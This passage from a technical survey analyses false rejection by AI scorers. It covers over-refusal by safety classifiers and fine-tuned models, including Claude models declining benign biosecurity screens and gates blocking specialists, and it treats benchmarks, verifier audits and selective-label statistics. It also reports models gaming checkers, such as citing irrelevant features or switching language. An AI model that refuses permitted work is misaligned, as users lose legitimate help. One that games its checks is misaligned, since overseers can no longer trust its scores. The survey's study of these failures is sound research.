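Checking an answer while the model is still writing it creates many chances to stop it wrongly. If a classifier has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a random spike in its score at each token (a word or part of a word), it has about a 1% chance of wrongly stopping a 1,000-token answer. Cunningham and colleagues train the probe on an average of its scores over a window of consecutive tokens, so that one stray value can't flag a whole answer.

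They tested the final system on real traffic in a "shadow deployment", where a classifier runs alongside the product. It flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 gate, even though the new system covers biological, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical ones. But a low average can hide a high rate among specialists. If one request in 1,000 were a graduate-level chemistry question and the gate blocked 26% of those questions, the blocks would be only 0.026% of traffic.

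### Refusals in biosecurity screening

In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) tested whether language models can screen biological sequences. They gave three Claude models 482 safe stand-ins for toxins and 362 benign sequences and asked for a verdict on each, but the models often declined to give one.

| Model | Toxin stand-ins declined | Benign sequences declined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
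| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Haiku allowed every sequence, including all the toxin stand-ins. Sonnet and Opus declined nearly the same share of the stand-ins, but Sonnet declined almost six times as many benign sequences as Opus.

The refusals were also a poor substitute for screening. Sonnet flagged 2.4% of the toxin stand-ins it gave a verdict on, and Opus flagged 28%. If refusals count as flags, Opus caught 83% of the toxin stand-ins and wrongly flagged 8% of the benign sequences. A classifier trained for the task caught 98.8% while wrongly flagging the same share of benign sequences.

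More than half of the test sequences were toxin stand-ins, so most of Sonnet's refusals were justified. In a laboratory where one sequence in 1,000 was a toxin, more than 99% of Sonnet's refusals would be mistakes.

All three models come from one developer, and the test doesn't show whether the refusals came from the models' training or from a separate filter. In an earlier measurement that Ali and colleagues mention, the provider's usage filter blocked the requests to Opus.

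### How correct labels still teach over-refusal

A model can learn to refuse harmless requests even when every label in its training data is correct. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models on 20,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers and 1,000 harmful ones with refusals. The two larger models then gave safe responses to over 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound harmful rose above 20%. The smallest model's probability of refusing an ordinary prompt reached about 10% partway through training.

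Their explanation is based on how training on one prompt affects another. Training a model to refuse a harmful prompt x changes its chance of refusing another prompt x′ by an amount roughly proportional to K(x′, x), which measures how similarly the two prompts depend on the model's parameters. K was high between harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and ordinary fine-tuning did not reduce it, so training the model to refuse the harmful prompts also made it refuse the harmless ones.

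Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* that adding such harmless prompts to the training data with helpful answers was not enough to solve the problem. On Gemma-7B, this raised the share of answered prompts from 70% to 81% on XSTest but lowered it from 62% to 58% on the hard part of another benchmark, OR-Bench.

They trace the remaining problem to the gradients, which give the direction in which each training example moves the model's parameters. For a harmless prompt, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of the helpful answer. One training step on harmful prompts changes m by approximately

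η(g_refuse · g_harm − g_help · g_harm),

where η is the learning rate, g_harm is the gradient from the harmful prompts, and g_refuse and g_help are the gradients for refusing and answering the harmless one. If the two products are 0.6 and 0.1 and η is 0.01, each step adds 0.005 to m. After 200 such steps, the odds of a refusal over the helpful answer are 2.7 times as high.

Training on a harmless prompt pushes the model towards answering it. But refusals are much alike, so the gradients from different harmful prompts point in similar directions and add up, while the gradients from harmless prompts vary more and partly cancel. In the model Chen and colleagues examined, the gradients from harmful prompts were closer to g_refuse than to g_help.

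They also plotted the model's internal representations of prompts. Harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful were visibly separate in a middle layer but overlapped more in deeper layers. Such plots show only two dimensions, so prompts that overlap there could still be separate in others. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two dimensions captured 47% of the variation in similar plots of Llama 3.

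Zhang and colleagues also trained simple probes to distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones using a model's activations. The probes did this well but classified harmless prompts from OR-Bench much like malicious ones. Their training data included no harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they may have learned to detect alarming subjects instead of harm. This result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that a middle layer separates the two.

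Models may also fail to use the right information when they have it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that models often failed to refuse harmful prompts in languages such as Swahili, even though they still distinguished them internally from harmless ones. The internal harm scores had shifted downwards, so a threshold that suited English was too high for Swahili. The study is about missed refusals, but an upward shift could cause models to refuse harmless prompts in the same way.

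### Training models to tell the difference

Lu and colleagues' fix, contrastive refinement, comes before the usual safety training. It uses 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 500 harmful prompts. Training pushes the representations of the two groups apart in a middle layer, concentrating on the pairs that are hardest to separate, while the later layers stay fixed. The safety training that follows should then cause fewer refusals of harmless prompts.

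After the repair, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of OR-Bench prompts, up from 34%, while its share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell only from 95% to 94%. Adding the harmless prompts to ordinary training instead raised the share of OR-Bench prompts answered to 53%. The repair made some other results worse. A language model that compared answers chose those of the repaired Qwen model only 45.8% of the time, and Llama-3-8B's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 56% to 51%.

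Chen and colleagues' method, GOAL, also separates the two groups, but it changes the gradients too. It finds the ten main directions of the gradients from harmful prompts, then removes those directions from the updates on harmless prompts that sound harmful. It leaves the updates on harmful prompts unchanged, so the pull towards refusal in the formula above remains. Compared with the original Gemma-7B, GOAL raised the share of XSTest prompts answered from 70% to 92%, and the share of safe responses on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 90% to 97%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached 96% on JailbreakBench, so most of the safety gain would have occurred without GOAL.

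A third method, from *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), needs no training. The researchers noticed that when a model wrongly refuses, a word such as "Sure" is often still among its candidates for the first word, with a low probability. Their method runs the model with and without an instruction to refuse everything, and uses the difference to identify the words that lead to refusals. It makes those words less likely when the two runs disagree and more likely when they agree.

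| Repair | Model | OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive refinement | Qwen2.5-7B | 34% → 71% | 95% → 94% |
| Contrastive refinement | Llama-3-8B | 59% → 85% | 93% → 91% |
| GOAL | Gemma-7B | 58% → 70% | 96% → 97% |
| Qi and colleagues' method | Llama-3-8B | 33% → 69% | 99.3% → 99.1% |

The first three rows start from ordinary safety training, and the last starts from the developer's released model. The papers also used different harmful prompts and different ways of detecting refusals, so the table shows that each repair works but not which is best.

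### Competing rewards

Kim and Kumar (2026) argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that when models reason before answering, the reasoning often just confirms a decision to refuse. To counter this, they reward the model for exploring how a harmful request could be carried out, and separately for giving a safe final answer. They hope that thinking through the harmful reading of a prompt will help the model recognise when a prompt has no such reading.

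For harmful prompts, the rewards come from a moderation classifier whose harm score M runs from 0 to 1:

reasoning reward = min(M(reasoning), 0.3)

answer reward = 1 − M(answer).

The cap of 0.3 removes any incentive to make the reasoning more harmful than that. Responses to harmless prompts are rewarded for helpfulness instead, so a model that refuses every prompt loses that reward.

Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards and applied the sum to the whole response. This failed because safe answers were easy to learn, so the reasoning reward soon dominated. The reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. They then skipped responses whose answers were already as safe as possible, but this made the reasoning less exploratory. They succeeded by applying the reasoning reward only to the reasoning and the answer reward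 only to the answer, with a separate GRPO advantage for each.

The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, scored 0.930 on a measure that combines safety under attack (s) with the share of harmless prompts answered (c). Training on answer safety alone gave 0.892, and applying the sum to the whole response gave 0.910. The measure is a quadratic mean, √((s² + c²)/2), which gives uneven results a higher score than a simple average would. A score of 0.930 could mean 93% on both parts, or perfect safety with 85% of harmless prompts answered.

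Kim and Kumar also forced the models into harmful reasoning by writing the first few sentences of it. SEAR's answers then averaged a safety score of 0.90 on one set of harmful prompts and 0.82 on another, compared with 0.87 and 0.77 for the model with the answer reward alone. The method would be better suited to products that hide the model's reasoning, since the reasoning may itself contain harmful details.

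### What over-refusal benchmarks measure

The main benchmarks consist of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and the usual score is the share that a model answers or refuses. Lu and colleagues describe five of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Harmless prompts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | People wrote them and experts checked them |
| OKTest | 300 | GPT-4 wrote them and people reviewed them |
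| CoCoNot | 379 | People wrote examples, GPT-4 added more, and both people and models checked them |
| OR-Bench | 1,319 | A language model wrote them and others checked them |
| PHTest | 3,269 | An automatic tool wrote them and GPT-4 checked them |

Refusal rates on harmless prompts vary widely between benchmarks. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B refused 5% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, 25% of those in OKTest and 67% of those in OR-Bench. These prompts were chosen to provoke refusals, so the rates don't show how often the model refuses ordinary requests. A change to a model can also improve its results on one benchmark and worsen them on another, as ordinary fine-tuning of Gemma-7B did.

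Some of the over-refusal measured on OR-Bench might be correct behaviour, because the models that checked its prompts may have let a few harmful ones through. Detecting refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", as Lu and colleagues did, undercounts over-refusal because evasive or useless answers count as compliance. XSTest is also a weak test of contrastive refinement, because that method uses the same 250 prompts for training.

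These benchmarks mostly test whether alarming words mislead a model. The 2025 gate instead had trouble with graduate-level chemistry questions, which were difficult and close to a dangerous subject. A model could learn to answer every question about killing a Python process and still refuse harmless questions about chemistry. Kim and Kumar partly address this gap with prompts from Fortress, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics.

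When estimating how often a classifier blocks harmless requests, the variety of prompts matters more than their number. Ali and colleagues' own screening system refused none of 288 legitimate gene-editing plans. If the plans were independent, the true refusal rate would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But the plans came from three templates, and 280 of them used the same template with a different gene filled in. If only the templates are counted as independent cases, the true refusal rate could be as high as 63% at the same confidence level.

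### Strict thresholds on current models

Over-refusal is still a problem for models released in 2026, especially in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic found that in cybersecurity tests of its programming tool, Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

Fable 5's gate sends blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that the gate sometimes catches harmless requests and triggers in under 5% of sessions on average, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Despite the headline, that figure includes justified triggers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI,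 reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

Anthropic says it chose "a wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1's classifiers because the model has stronger cybersecurity skills. It accepts that the classifiers will block some benign uses while it works on their accuracy. It reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

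The LessWrong commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Anthropic would not have released the model without a strict classifier, so users would have had Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. It still calls for the trigger rate to fall to 1% and then 0.1%, since most requests are not malicious.

That argument works for someone whose requests rarely trigger the gate, but a biologist whose questions nearly always do is in effect paying a higher price for Opus 4.8. The Executive Brief also reports that customers and researchers complained about blocks on their first message, and argues that even a low error rate can affect millions of people and weaken their trust in safety measures.

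The two sides are partly arguing about different numbers. An average of 5% could mean that every user has one session in twenty blocked, or that one user in twenty has every session blocked. Anthropic could answer much of the specialists' complaint by publishing false rejection rates for each field, which would require checking a sample of the blocked requests.

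## How to test for underestimation

Reviewing only accepted or high-scoring outputs can reveal exploitation but not false rejection. Someone who reads only the answers a checker accepted may find wrong ones, but can't find the correct ones it rejected. Similarly, reviewing the requests a safety filter let through can't show how many harmless ones it blocked. Training logs can't reveal these errors either, because they record only the scorer's own verdicts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer observes during training is generally not enough to detect even wrongly accepted answers, so it adds outside audits.

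Five tests look at the other side of the decision:

1. Score a held-out set of known good behaviour throughout training.
2. Re-judge a random sample of what the scorer rejected.
3. Compare a critic's predictions with the returns that follow, by action and by region of the task as well as on average.
4. Let a small random share of rejected options through, where that is safe.
5. Replace the scorer with a trusted one for a short run and measure the gain.

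### Outcomes that nobody observes

A person can mark a rejected answer again, but a rejected action was never taken, so it has no result to check. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty and illustrated it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. The related problem in medicine is *verification bias*, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. If doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who already look ill, they won't learn how many of the others are ill.

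D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes helping a microlender compare a model with its loan officers. Repayment records showed which was right when the model was stricter than the officers, but there were no such records for loans that the officers refused and the model would have approved. Past records can therefore show that a lender approves too many loans, but not that it refuses too many.

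More data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose 15% of all applicants are people the officers rejected but the model would approve. If all of them would repay, these cases add 15 percentage points to the officers' error rate and none to the model's. If all would default, they add 15 points to the model's error rate instead. The difference between the two error rates is therefore uncertain over a 30-point range, however many years of records the lender has.

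Lakkaraju and colleagues' own method, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released and has the model detain more of them until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. It then compares how many of those still free fail to return to court with how many of the stricter judge's releases do. This tests the model only as a stricter version of the lenient judge, so it can't identify people whom every judge wrongly detained.

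*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that keeps retraining its model on its own loans. The lender gains 1 if a borrower repays, loses 1 if the borrower defaults and gets 0 for refusing. Mistaken approvals lead to defaults that correct the model, but a mistaken refusal adds no training data, so the lender can repeat the mistake forever, as in the hot stove effect.

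Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give an extreme example in which every applicant would repay, but the model approves only the 10% who belong to one group. Everyone it approves repays, so its precision is 100% while its false rejection rate is 90%. Retraining makes things worse because the model has a single parameter, which can raise its estimate for the approved group only by lowering its estimate for everyone else.

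### Scoring behaviour that is known to be good

The easiest test starts from behaviour that somebody has already confirmed as good, such as the expert lifts that Xu and Denil held out, so it doesn't need the missing outcomes.

The set should also contain known failures, because a scorer that accepts everything would pass a test made up only of successes. Failures also help to interpret a fall in scores. For example, a discriminator's score of 0.5 for expert behaviour is not a concern if failures still score near zero, but if successes and failures score similarly, the reward no longer distinguishes between them.

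For answer checkers, a program can produce the good examples. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that can't change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection of these rewrites must be a mistake, so nobody has to mark them by hand. Other rewrites changed the meaning on purpose, to test for false acceptances. In total, the study used 43 kinds of rewriting and four checkers, which gave 307,420 verdicts.

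Xin also separated rejections from crashes. One checker accepted only 87.3% of the equivalent answers, but every verdict it returned was correct. It failed to parse the rest. A training program that gives zero reward after a crash would penalise those answers as if they had been rejected, but the fix is a better parser rather than a looser definition of equality.

A held-out set can mislead if it differs from what the policy produces. Xin calls the measured rates a lower bound on false rejections in real outputs, because models also write correct answers in ways that the rewrites don't cover. But the rates could also be too high. About half of the rewrites that the default configuration of Math-Verify judged changed only whitespace or punctuation, and a model that rarely adds a stray full stop would rarely have a correct answer rejected because of one. The over-refusal benchmarks for safety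 classifiers have the same limitation, since their prompts aren't a sample of ordinary requests.

The examples also have to stay out of the scorer's training data, because an overfitted scorer may still accept those it has already seen.

### Looking for errors before training

If the designer can make examples of known quality, most of this testing can happen before training starts. For *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where the intended reward can be computed exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's use of a tool, and a language model has to explain each decision. The rules have only 124,416 possible inputs, so a program can work out which features of a case mattered to the decision.

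They then damaged the checker in several ways and used each damaged version to score prepared explanations, some faithful, some padded with irrelevant reasons and some wrong. For each version they measured the *signed gap*, which is its average score minus the true average, so a negative gap means that it underestimates on average. They also measured the *selection error*, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error.

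| Checker | Selection error |
|---|---|
| Looks only at whether the decision is right | 0.504 |
| Looks only at whether the cited reasons are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 |
| Misreads each cited or uncited feature 15% of the time | 0.143 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 |

Selection error is more useful than the signed gap, because lowering every score equally changes the signed gap but not which of two outputs is chosen. Together with a short pilot run, the two measures predicted what kind of trouble each checker would cause in training, but not how much, since the size of the damage varied from one set of runs to another. The task is also unusual because its true reward can be computed, and the models had only about 4 billion parameters.

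For reward models that judge open-ended text, the designer can search for underestimates automatically. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, start with a language model trained to give good responses. At each step they take its k most likely next tokens and pick the one that minimises

r(x, y) − α log π(token),

where r is the reward model's score for the text so far, π is the language model's probability for the token and α controls how much fluency matters. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would favour unlikely tokens.) The result should be a response that is still good but that the reward model dislikes. It counts as a failure of the reward model if it scores below a known bad response to the same prompt.

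Two simpler searches, random edits and prompting for particular attributes, found bad responses that scored too high but failed to find good responses that scored too low. A designer who relied on them would conclude that the reward model's only error was scoring responses too high.

Pathmanathan and Huang added the failures, correctly labelled, to the training data. This made the reward model less sensitive to most of the changes they tested, such as padding and misspelling, but its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Because the search can make a response worse while lowering its score, someone has to confirm that the response is still good (they used GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5). The search also proves only that underestimates exist, so a designer who wants to know how often the policy runs into them has to sample the policy's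 own outputs.

### Marking a sample of rejections again

Suppose a checker has judged 10,000 answers. It accepted 4,000, and a review finds that 99% of those are correct. This review alone would make the checker look excellent. A person then marks 200 of the 6,000 rejected answers, chosen at random, and finds that 77 are correct. That is 38.5%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.385 × 0.615 / 200) = 6.7 points.

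Applying the 38.5% to all 6,000 rejections gives the full picture:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3,960 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Rejected (estimated) | 2,310 | 3,690 | 6,000 |
| Total | 6,270 | 3,730 | 10,000 |

The false rejection rate is 2,310/6,270, or about 37%. The margin on the sample puts it somewhere between 32% and 41%.

The 38.5% and the 37% are close only by coincidence. If the checker had accepted 9,000 answers and rejected 1,000, the same sample would imply a false rejection rate of about 4%. For the same reason, the 38.5% in Xu and colleagues' audit of Prime Verifier corresponded to a false rejection rate of only about 10%.

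The audit also gives Youden's J, the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate. Here it is 0.63 − 0.01 = 0.62. Rad and colleagues advise measuring J early, because extra computation will not help if J is zero or negative.

The margin of 6.7 points assumes 200 independent answers. Answers to the same question break that assumption, as the correlation of 0.53 mentioned earlier shows. It comes from *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), where Xin also calculates the effect on sample size. For groups of k answers with a correlation of ρ, the sample carries as much information as a sample smaller by a factor of

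1 + (k − 1)ρ,

which is 4.7 for groups of eight. If the 200 rejections came from 25 questions and were equally correlated, they would be worth only about 42 independent ones. The margin would grow to 14.6 points, and the false rejection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 45%. Taking one answer from each question avoids most of this loss.

A random sample can also miss a problem in a small subject. If geometry makes up 5% of the rejections, the sample will contain about ten geometry answers, too few to tell a checker that rejects everything in geometry from one that is merely strict. The remedy is to draw a separate sample for each subject and weight each result by that subject's share of all rejections.

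### When the second judge is wrong

Marking by hand is slow, so many developers use a language model as the second judge. Its errors can swamp the result. Take the language-model verifier from the earlier table of error rates, which accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If only 5% of a checker's rejections were mistakes, this judge would still call about 36% of them correct:

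0.05 × 0.838 + 0.95 × 0.336 = 0.36.

The calculation can also be reversed to estimate how many rejections were mistakes. If that judge had produced the 77 acceptances in the audit, the best estimate would be (0.385 − 0.336)/(1 − 0.336 − 0.162), or about 10% of the rejections. The estimated false rejection rate would drop from 37% to about 13%. Dividing by the denominator, 0.502, also doubles the margin of error to 13 points, so the sample would be consistent with no false rejections.

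This correction needs the second judge's error rates on rejected answers in particular, which may be harder to judge than average. A person can estimate these rates by marking a small part of the same sample. Mixing in some accepted answers and hiding the first verdict helps keep the judge from assuming that every answer was rejected.

The opposite danger is that the judge makes the same mistakes as the checker. If neither can read interval notation, the audit will confirm every false rejection of an interval. Adding judges helps less when their errors overlap, so a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judges would be. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models together carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 out of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer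 than one such item.

Human annotators can also share blind spots. In Xin's study of answer groups, two annotators agreed on all 200 answers that both marked. Xin considers this level of agreement suspiciously high for a task with ambiguous cases and recommends repeating the annotation with a blinded protocol.

### Comparing a critic's predictions with returns

A critic predicts the discounted return, which the agent can later observe. If the critic gave a robot arm's grip 0.6 and the discounted return that followed was 0.9, the prediction was too low by 0.3. Because returns vary between episodes, it takes an average over many of them to show whether the critic is too low in general.

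A critic can have an average error of zero and still score some situations far too low. This happens, for example, if it is 0.1 too high in 90% of situations and 0.9 too low in the rest. The designer should therefore average the error separately for each type of action and each part of the task, such as slippery objects or the far corner of the tray.

Even then, the comparison covers only the actions the policy takes, and the policy takes them because their estimates are high. In the earlier example of two equal grips, the chosen grip's estimate is 0.1 too high on average and the rejected grip's is 0.1 too low, but the returns would reveal only the first error. In a simulator, the designer can test the rejected action by restoring a saved situation, forcing that action once and letting the policy continue.

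Time limits can also hide underestimation. Suppose a walking robot earns 3 per step and γ is 0.99, so walking forever is worth 300. If the program stops the episode after another 100 steps, the recorded return from that point will be only 190. A critic that predicts 250 is 50 too low but appears to be 60 too high. The comparison should use situations far from the cut-off, or add an estimate of the missing rewards to the recorded return. SAC also needs an adjustment because its critic's values include the bonus for varied actions, which recorded returns usually leave out.

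### Bellman calibration

Full returns aren't available if the only data are recordings of a different policy. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a check that needs just single steps. It applies to a value estimate v(s) for each situation s. Group together the situations with the same estimate, and ask whether that estimate equals the average of the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next situation:

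v(S) = E[R + γv(S′) | v(S)].

The estimate is *Bellman calibrated* if this holds in every group. If the right-hand side is higher in a group, the estimates there are too low compared with what follows. Since another policy chose the recorded actions, van der Laan and Kallus correct the average by both reweighting the actions and modelling the next-step values, and the result is right if either the weights or the model is right.

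A small gap can mean a large underestimate. If every estimate is too low by c, so is the estimate for the next situation, and the two sides differ by only (1 − γ)c. When γ is 0.99, a critic that is 5.6 too low everywhere, as in the earlier example of two critics, would have a gap of about 0.06. Van der Laan and Kallus prove a bound with the same factor. The error in the values can be 1/(1 − γ) times the calibration error, or 100 times here, and more if the data cover the task unevenly.

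A calibration check can also miss errors completely. Suppose the critic gives 0.5 to two situations just before the end of an episode, when one is worth 0.3 and the other 0.7. Their average is 0.5, so the critic is calibrated, but its scores give a policy no basis for choosing the better one. Van der Laan and Kallus therefore describe calibration as a minimal requirement.

They also offer a correction that replaces each estimate with a new one based only on the original number. One version, isotonic regression, never reverses the order of two estimates, so it can't move an undervalued option ahead of a worse one that scored higher. It can bring a critic's values back to the right scale, which might help prevent the kind of early collapse that Nakamoto and colleagues observed when practice began.

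### Letting some rejected options through

When a rejected option has no observable outcome, the designer may have to try it. Statisticians often correct a biased sample by weighting each observed case by one divided by its chance of being observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that standard corrections often don't work for selective labels, where past decisions determine which outcomes are observed. If a lender always refuses a certain kind of applicant, the chance of observing whether they would repay is zero, and no weight can correct for that. If the lender instead approves a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, each one approved gets a weight of 20.

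Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 applicants but then lends to 50 of them, chosen at random, and 30 repay. With the bank loan problem's payoffs, the average refused loan would earn 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the policy seems to give up about 200 per 1,000 refusals. But the margin of error on the 60% repayment rate is nearly 14 points, so the true rate could be below the break-even point of 50%. With 100 loans and the same repayment rate, the margin would be just under 10 points. If only 30% of refused applicants would repay, a trial of 100 loans would lose about 40.

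Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm, PLOT, is designed to test fewer bad options. When the model would refuse an applicant, PLOT sometimes retrains a copy of it as though that applicant had repaid. If the copy now predicts repayment, PLOT approves the loan. The assumed repayment has little effect on the copy's prediction where the lender already has many similar cases and a large effect where it has few. In their analysis, PLOT was three to five times more likely to overturn a wrong refusal than a right one, and its total losses on three datasets were competitive with those of other methods. However, its approvals are no longer a random sample, so they can't be used directly to estimate the false rejection rate.

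A trial may understate an option's potential. A robot arm that has never practised a grip will probably be clumsy with it at first, even if that grip would be the best after training. A few failed attempts are then evidence of the current policy's skill with the grip, not of the grip's potential.

Random release is unsuitable for a filter that protects against serious harm. If a classifier lets through 1% of the requests it would normally block, someone who sends the same dangerous request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Reviewers can instead read the blocked requests and judge them without answering them. For the robot arm, an engineer could limit trials to light objects and low speeds.

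### Training with a trusted scorer

The other tests measure how often the scorer is wrong. To learn whether its errors affect behaviour, the designer can train two copies of the same policy, one with the usual scorer and one with a trusted scorer, and compare the trained policies. Żołna and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, using oracle filtering.

Completely replacing the learned scorer with a trusted one removes both false acceptances and false rejections, so it can't show which kind of error caused the damage. A more informative test has the trusted scorer overrule only the rejections in one run and only the acceptances in another. The final test also has to score the newly accepted behaviour correctly, or the gain won't show up in the results.

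Chance can easily produce a difference between two runs. Arunkumar and colleagues trained twice with the exact reward and got final scores of 0.838 and 0.905, so a gain of 0.05 from a single pair of runs would mean very little. A short run can also make slower learning look like a permanent loss.

Some models improve even when the rewards are random. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones, so a trusted scorer added less than 8 points over a worthless one. The effect mostly disappeared with other model families, so repeating the test on a second family is a useful precaution.

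Another version of the test takes less compute because it needs no second run. The trusted scorer rates every output during ordinary training, but the policy isn't trained on those ratings. Comparing them with the scores used for training shows when the two begin to diverge, but not how much better the policy would have become if trained on the trusted ratings.

### Telling underestimation from other problems

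A policy may fail to improve because its scorer is too strict, because it has learned to exploit the scorer, or because it lacks the ability. The tests distinguish these causes better together than alone.

| Sign | Underestimation | Exploitation | Weak policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | Low, flat or falling | High or rising | Low or flat |
| Trusted score for the same outputs | Higher than the learned reward | Lower than the learned reward, often falling | About the same as the learned reward |
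| Random sample of rejections | Many are good | No clear pattern | Few are good |
| Random sample of acceptances | Mostly good | Many are bad | Mostly good, but there are few of them |
| Held-out good behaviour | Often scores low | Often scores high | Scores high |
| Short run with a trusted scorer | Good behaviour becomes more common | The exploited behaviour becomes less common | Little change |

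The exploitation column fits the results from Arunkumar and colleagues' checker, which tested only whether the cited reasons were enough. The reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, and the model learned to cite eight features when only three mattered.

If a training run has no learning signal, its checker may be scoring answers either too high or too low. In one experiment, the checker looked only at the decision, and 137 of 150 training steps taught the model nothing because every explanation had the right decision and got full marks. A checker that rejects every answer in a group also produces zero advantages. The average reward is near 1 in the first case and near 0 in the second, so it shows which error is present.

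Both errors can also occur together. The Qwen model got around a checker that rejected English by learning to answer in Chinese. By the end, its reward was rising and most of its rewarded answers were correct, so nearly every sign in the table would have looked healthy. Only scoring known good answers in English would have exposed the problem, because they would still have received zero.

### Error rates that change during training

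A test result from the start of training may not hold at the end. Xin cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that rule-based checkers reject a larger share of correct answers as models get stronger, because stronger models write their answers in more varied ways. Verifiers can also accept a larger share of wrong answers from stronger models. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

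Some measures, such as the share of rejections that are mistakes, change with the model's accuracy even if the checker stays the same. Suppose a checker always rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. If the model is right 20% of the time, the checker rejects 820 of 1,000 answers, and 20 of those rejections (2.4%) are mistakes. If the model is right 90% of the time, the checker rejects 190, and 90 of those (47%) are mistakes. Someone who tracked only this share would think the checker had become much worse.

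Gupta and Joshi's survey ends with a reporting protocol intended to make results from different studies comparable. These are its main items:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Name, version, settings and the share of outputs that get a verdict, with separate details for the grader used in the final test |
| Errors | Both error rates, or J with a margin, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and whether the errors follow a pattern |
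| Training | A trusted score alongside the training reward, the final and best versions of the model, and the variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one family of models, a comparison with random rewards, tests newer than the model, and results by problem and category |
| Data | Checked answer keys, and the verdicts and code |

Measuring only at the start and the end could miss changes in between, so a check every few hundred steps would give a fuller account. The protocol also includes a breakdown by category only in the final evaluation, but the error rates need to be broken down by category too.

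## Choosing how pessimistic to be

Suppose a scorer gives a probability p that an answer or action is good, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. Let C be the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection. Accepting costs (1 − p)C on average and rejecting costs pR, so accepting is the better choice when

p > C/(C + R).

If a false acceptance is 100 times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold is 100/101, or about 0.99. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. Conversely, a threshold of t implies that a false acceptance is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a false rejection. The assembly robots in PAKT earned a reward only for scores above 0.85, which is right if a false acceptance is about 5.7 times as bad as a false rejection.

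The rule needs an accurate p that accounts for how common good items are. A designer who lowers p to be safe and also sets a high threshold to be safe has counted the same caution twice. Suppose a detector outputs 0.9 for lifts that succeed 99.5% of the time. If accepting a lift that fails is 100 times as bad as rejecting one that would succeed, the arm should accept those lifts, but a threshold of 0.99 on the detector's output rejects them all.

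### When errors repeat

The rule treats every decision as separate, but a policy that learns will repeat some errors and correct others. Suppose a robot arm could try an unfamiliar grip. A good grip gains 0.1 on each lift, and a bad one breaks an object worth 1. For a single lift, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

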